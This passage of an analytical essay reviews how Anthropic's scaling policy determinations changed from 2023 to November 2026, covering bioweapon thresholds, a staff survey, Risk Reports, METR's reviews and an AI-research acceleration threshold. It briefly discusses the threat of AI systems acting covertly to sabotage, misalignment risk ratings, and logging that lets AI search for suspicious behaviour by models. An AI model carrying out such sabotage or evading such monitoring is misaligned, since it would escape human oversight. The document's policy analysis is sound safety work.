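The other complaint was about a promise in Anthropic's first RSP, from 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day of the launch, pointed out that the company had committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. This included "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to the next level. Anthropic had dropped the promise in version 2.1, seven weeks before the launch, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

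A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that changes went through a defined process. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. That is correct, and Anthropic tested Opus 4 against those thresholds before the release, but Obsolete is right that the original promise went further. A commitment to set warning signs in advance would have pushed Anthropic to decide what score on the creative biology questions should worry it. Instead, it compared Opus 4 with the previous model, a method it admitted can hide gradual progress towards a threshold.

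### Biological determinations later in 2025

Anthropic ran the full process less often after Opus 4. It released Claude Opus 4.1 in August after finding that the model was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4, so the policy required no new tests. Anthropic voluntarily ran some automated ones.

Anthropic used the same exemption in September. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports automated tests and comparisons with the two Opus models, but no uplift trial and no questioning by outside experts. Sonnet 4.5 scored 89 and 88 per cent on the virology tasks, above the rule-in line on both, yet Anthropic repeated that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the weapons threshold. It explained that passing a rule-in test is not decisive, since the chief executive and the RSO weigh all the evidence. Its account of the decision mentions the RSO's oversight but not the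 Frontier Red Team or a critique by the stress-testers. The shortcut was reasonable for a model that was getting ASL-3 anyway, but it meant that Anthropic chose the model's safeguards by comparing it with others whose own status it had never determined.

In the November system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic mentions the team again and describes the same sequence of report, critique and decision as in May. By then ASL-3 was no longer in dispute, and the difficult biological question was whether the model had reached the threshold for helping state programmes. In a trial with experts, Opus 4.5 was meaningfully more helpful than earlier models. Participants using it scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors, but their remaining errors still made their plans unworkable.

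Anthropic determined that Opus 4.5 did not cross the threshold, but conceded that the case was "less clear" than it would have liked, partly because it knew little about state weapons programmes. This was partly because it lacked access to the relevant information. The judgement may well be correct, but Anthropic cleared Opus 4.5 in November despite admitted doubts, after refusing in May to clear Opus 4 on a trial result that was inside its own acceptable range. The stronger safeguards were ready to use in May, whereas version 2.2 of the policy, still in force in November, had never specified what ASL-4 safeguards would be.

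## How the process changed with Risk Reports in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an AI researcher. The threshold for this came from version 2.1 of the policy, which had split an older threshold in two. A model reached the lower threshold if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities.

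Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but conceded that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a Sabotage Risk Report on the danger that the model might pursue harmful goals, even though its policy at the time required an argument about that danger only for models past the threshold.

### A survey in place of a test

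In its first Risk Report, also from February, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Most of the company's autonomy tests were saturated, meaning Claude did so well on them that they no longer measured its limits.

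Once a model passes a rule-out test, its score no longer shows whether it is just above the pass mark or far beyond it. Testers can write harder tasks, but that is slow. Outside evaluators have the same problem. METR (2026) gave a later model, Claude Mythos 5, 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and still could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this view partly on trends and on information from Anthropic.

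When tests can no longer settle what a model can do, the best available evidence comes from people who use it for research every day. The Frontier Red Team specializes in designing tests and drawing out hidden abilities, but that expertise doesn't give its opinion of Claude as a research assistant more weight than a colleague's.

The survey was a weak replacement. Its main question was whether Opus 4.6 could take over from an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 40 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero, even though a 40 per cent chance is far from "very low" risk.

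Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never directly answered the question, so METR objected to Anthropic's statement that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of those exchanges. Following up only on the worrying answers could still bias the result, since nobody asked the other 11 whether they had been too relaxed.

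The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told participants that the survey was a main input for ruling the next safety level in or out, and introduced the key question with a label about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor problems. It was more concerned about the coarse answers and about whether employees can judge AI's effect on their work at all. Its own earlier trials with software developers had given it reason to doubt that they can.

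METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it released the model. METR also thought Anthropic was asking too narrow a question, because progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

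### What the policy now requires

Version 3.0 of the policy moved the formal judgement from individual models to the company's models as a group. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly released models and any internal models that could add significant risk. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain publicly, usually in the system card, how the model changes the analysis.

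Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) sets out the procedure for Risk Reports. Like a Capability Report under the 2024 procedure, a Risk Report discusses thresholds, but it also estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify that risk.

| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Capability Report on a model | Risk Report across models |
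| Author | "We" | "Internal subject matter experts" |
| Internal criticism | Likely, for high-stakes issues | Always sought |
| Decision | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive and RSO |
| Board and trust | Informed before deployment | Informed after approval; must approve if the case leans heavily on comparison with other developers |

Neither the Capability Report nor the Alignment Stress-Testing team appears in the main text of version 3.1. The policy still requires criticism, and the written requirement is firmer than before because drafters must ask for comprehensive feedback on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. Someone at Anthropic did review the February report, and METR received that review. But the policy doesn't require the critics to come from a separate team, and that separation was the main strength of the 2025 arrangement.

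The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust now learn of ordinary decisions later than they did under version 2.0 of the policy. In return, the trust gained regular briefings and its powers over outside review in April 2026.

Version 3.1 requires outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the AI research threshold and the report's public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusion. The reviewer can't have a financial stake in Anthropic, and the individuals doing the work can't have close personal ties to Anthropic's staff. Anthropic must show the reviewer the report with only legally necessary redactions and ask it for public comments within 30 days.

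METR's early reviews therefore went beyond what the policy required, but they had limits. For its March review, METR saw an unredacted copy of the Sabotage Risk Report (METR, 2026). It then began its official review of the February Risk Report on 6 March and published the result on 8 May (METR, 2026), long after the decision on Opus 4.6. Anthropic could have vetoed that publication but did not, and it made no redactions. Still, an evaluator that needs the company's permission to publish is less independent than the word "external" suggests.

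### The Frontier Red Team's place in the 2026 documents

The Frontier Red Team's clearest public credit in 2026 is for the cyber results in the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Those results can't trigger a capability determination by themselves, because the policy still has no cyber threshold.

The team's results can still matter indirectly. The sabotage threat concerns AI systems that could act covertly with access to sensitive assets, and a model that is good at breaking into computers has more ways to do that. Anyone arguing that Claude couldn't carry out serious sabotage would want those results.

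It is harder to tell who now assesses models' capabilities in biological weapons and automated research. The "internal subject matter experts" could easily include the Frontier Red Team, given its work on the 2025 weapons trials, but version 3.1 doesn't assign either subject to a team. METR attributes the staff survey only to Anthropic. The public description of the process is less specific than it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

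The team may also have influenced a formal judgement through a review of incidents that occurred during evaluations of Anthropic's models, which the company published under the team's name in July 2026. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's second Risk Report. The Risk Report covered February to July, so it could have taken the incidents into account. The timing makes a connection plausible but does not prove that the review caused the change, and the team's name on the review does not establish who investigated the incidents.

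A rating can also rise without any new finding about what Claude can do. The same commentary describes a retroactive increase in the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after Anthropic discovered an 11-month gap in its classifiers. Capability tests would not have revealed this increase, which came from a missing safeguard.

These disclosures are an advantage of the new format. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he was sceptical of periodic reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. However, outside scrutiny of the misalignment rating was fairly light. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic again had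 the right to veto publication.

### How Anthropic measures faster research

Version 3.0 also replaced the AI research threshold. Under the wording clarified in version 3.1, the new threshold can be met in two ways. Claude could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, with automation as a plausible cause of much of the speedup.

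Anthropic illustrates the second route with an example in which, in a normal year, the computing power used for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold combined gain. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled if a single year brings an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples that year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

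Researchers need to speed up by much more than a factor of 2 to achieve this. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity while working at METR, estimated the required speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). New algorithms depend on experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research labour. Two to three times faster progress therefore takes four to nine times the labour, and Cotra raised this to roughly 10 times because good ideas get harder to find. The model is very simple, but it explains how employees could feel many times more productive while the company was still close to the threshold.

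In the public version of the August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. It was less confident in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

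METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but judged it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) adds in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

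The burden of proof in version 2 would have made it hard to find this threshold "not reached" when a crossing was plausible but unproven. Version 3.1 instead counts the threshold as met when Anthropic determines that it has been, so the question could be left for further study.

The same day, METR released a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

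Brinsa's account shows why it is hard to tell when the threshold has been crossed. METR's main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase. This matters because, according to Cotra, the July 2026 version of the policy measures acceleration against the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. METR estimated, subjectively, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, thought the threshold had probably been crossed already.

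### The determination of November 2026

Anthropic's position changed within about two weeks, mostly in successive versions of the document for its share sale, which Zinner compared.

- **26 October:** Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November:** it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
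- **9 November:** in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- **10 November:** it told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

The last two statements are compatible. The system card concerns one released model, while Anthropic explained in the filing that its determination reflected its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not its observations of current ones. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A reader who followed only the system cards would have got the opposite impression.

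Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, offered about 801 million new shares at an expected price of $70 to $78, which would raise between $56 billion and $62.5 billion before costs. The offering complicates the company's incentives, because fast progress attracts investors but a company selling shares also has strong reasons to disclose a known risk. The filing alone can't show which consideration mattered more, if either did.

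Anthropic argues for using forecasts because much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time benchmark scores show an acceleration, the research behind it is over, and a company that waits for proof will act too late. That is a good reason to accept softer evidence when raising an alarm. It is much less of a reason to rely on soft evidence, such as the staff survey on Opus 4.6, to rule out a danger, because a mistake there leaves the danger unaddressed, whereas a false alarm leads to extra precautions.

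The objection that such rulings are impressionistic is still reasonable. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not identify the future models, say how much acceleration it expected from them or give a date. Anthropic also redacted forecasts for future models from METR's public assessment, along with most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, who was again serving as RSO, gave the same reason and argued that the information was commercially sensitive, but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The concern about speeding up rivals is legitimate, particularly if faster AI development is itself the danger, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's.

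Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. Its plans for that point include ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also wants its internal red-teaming to find more ways around its safeguards than its bug bounty participants can. Anthropic began some of this work early, reporting in April that it had launched the planned security projects.

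In version 3.1, Anthropic commits to delaying development if necessary when it has built, or will soon build, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to do the same. Anthropic would need to know a lot about its competitors' unreleased models to have that evidence.

It is also unclear whether the determination requires outside review. Version 3.1 requires it when a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the threshold, and the November determination did not name a model. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, likewise considered the filing a strong precursor to a formal determination about a model, but not enough to resolve its question about whether Anthropic would make one by May 2027. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.
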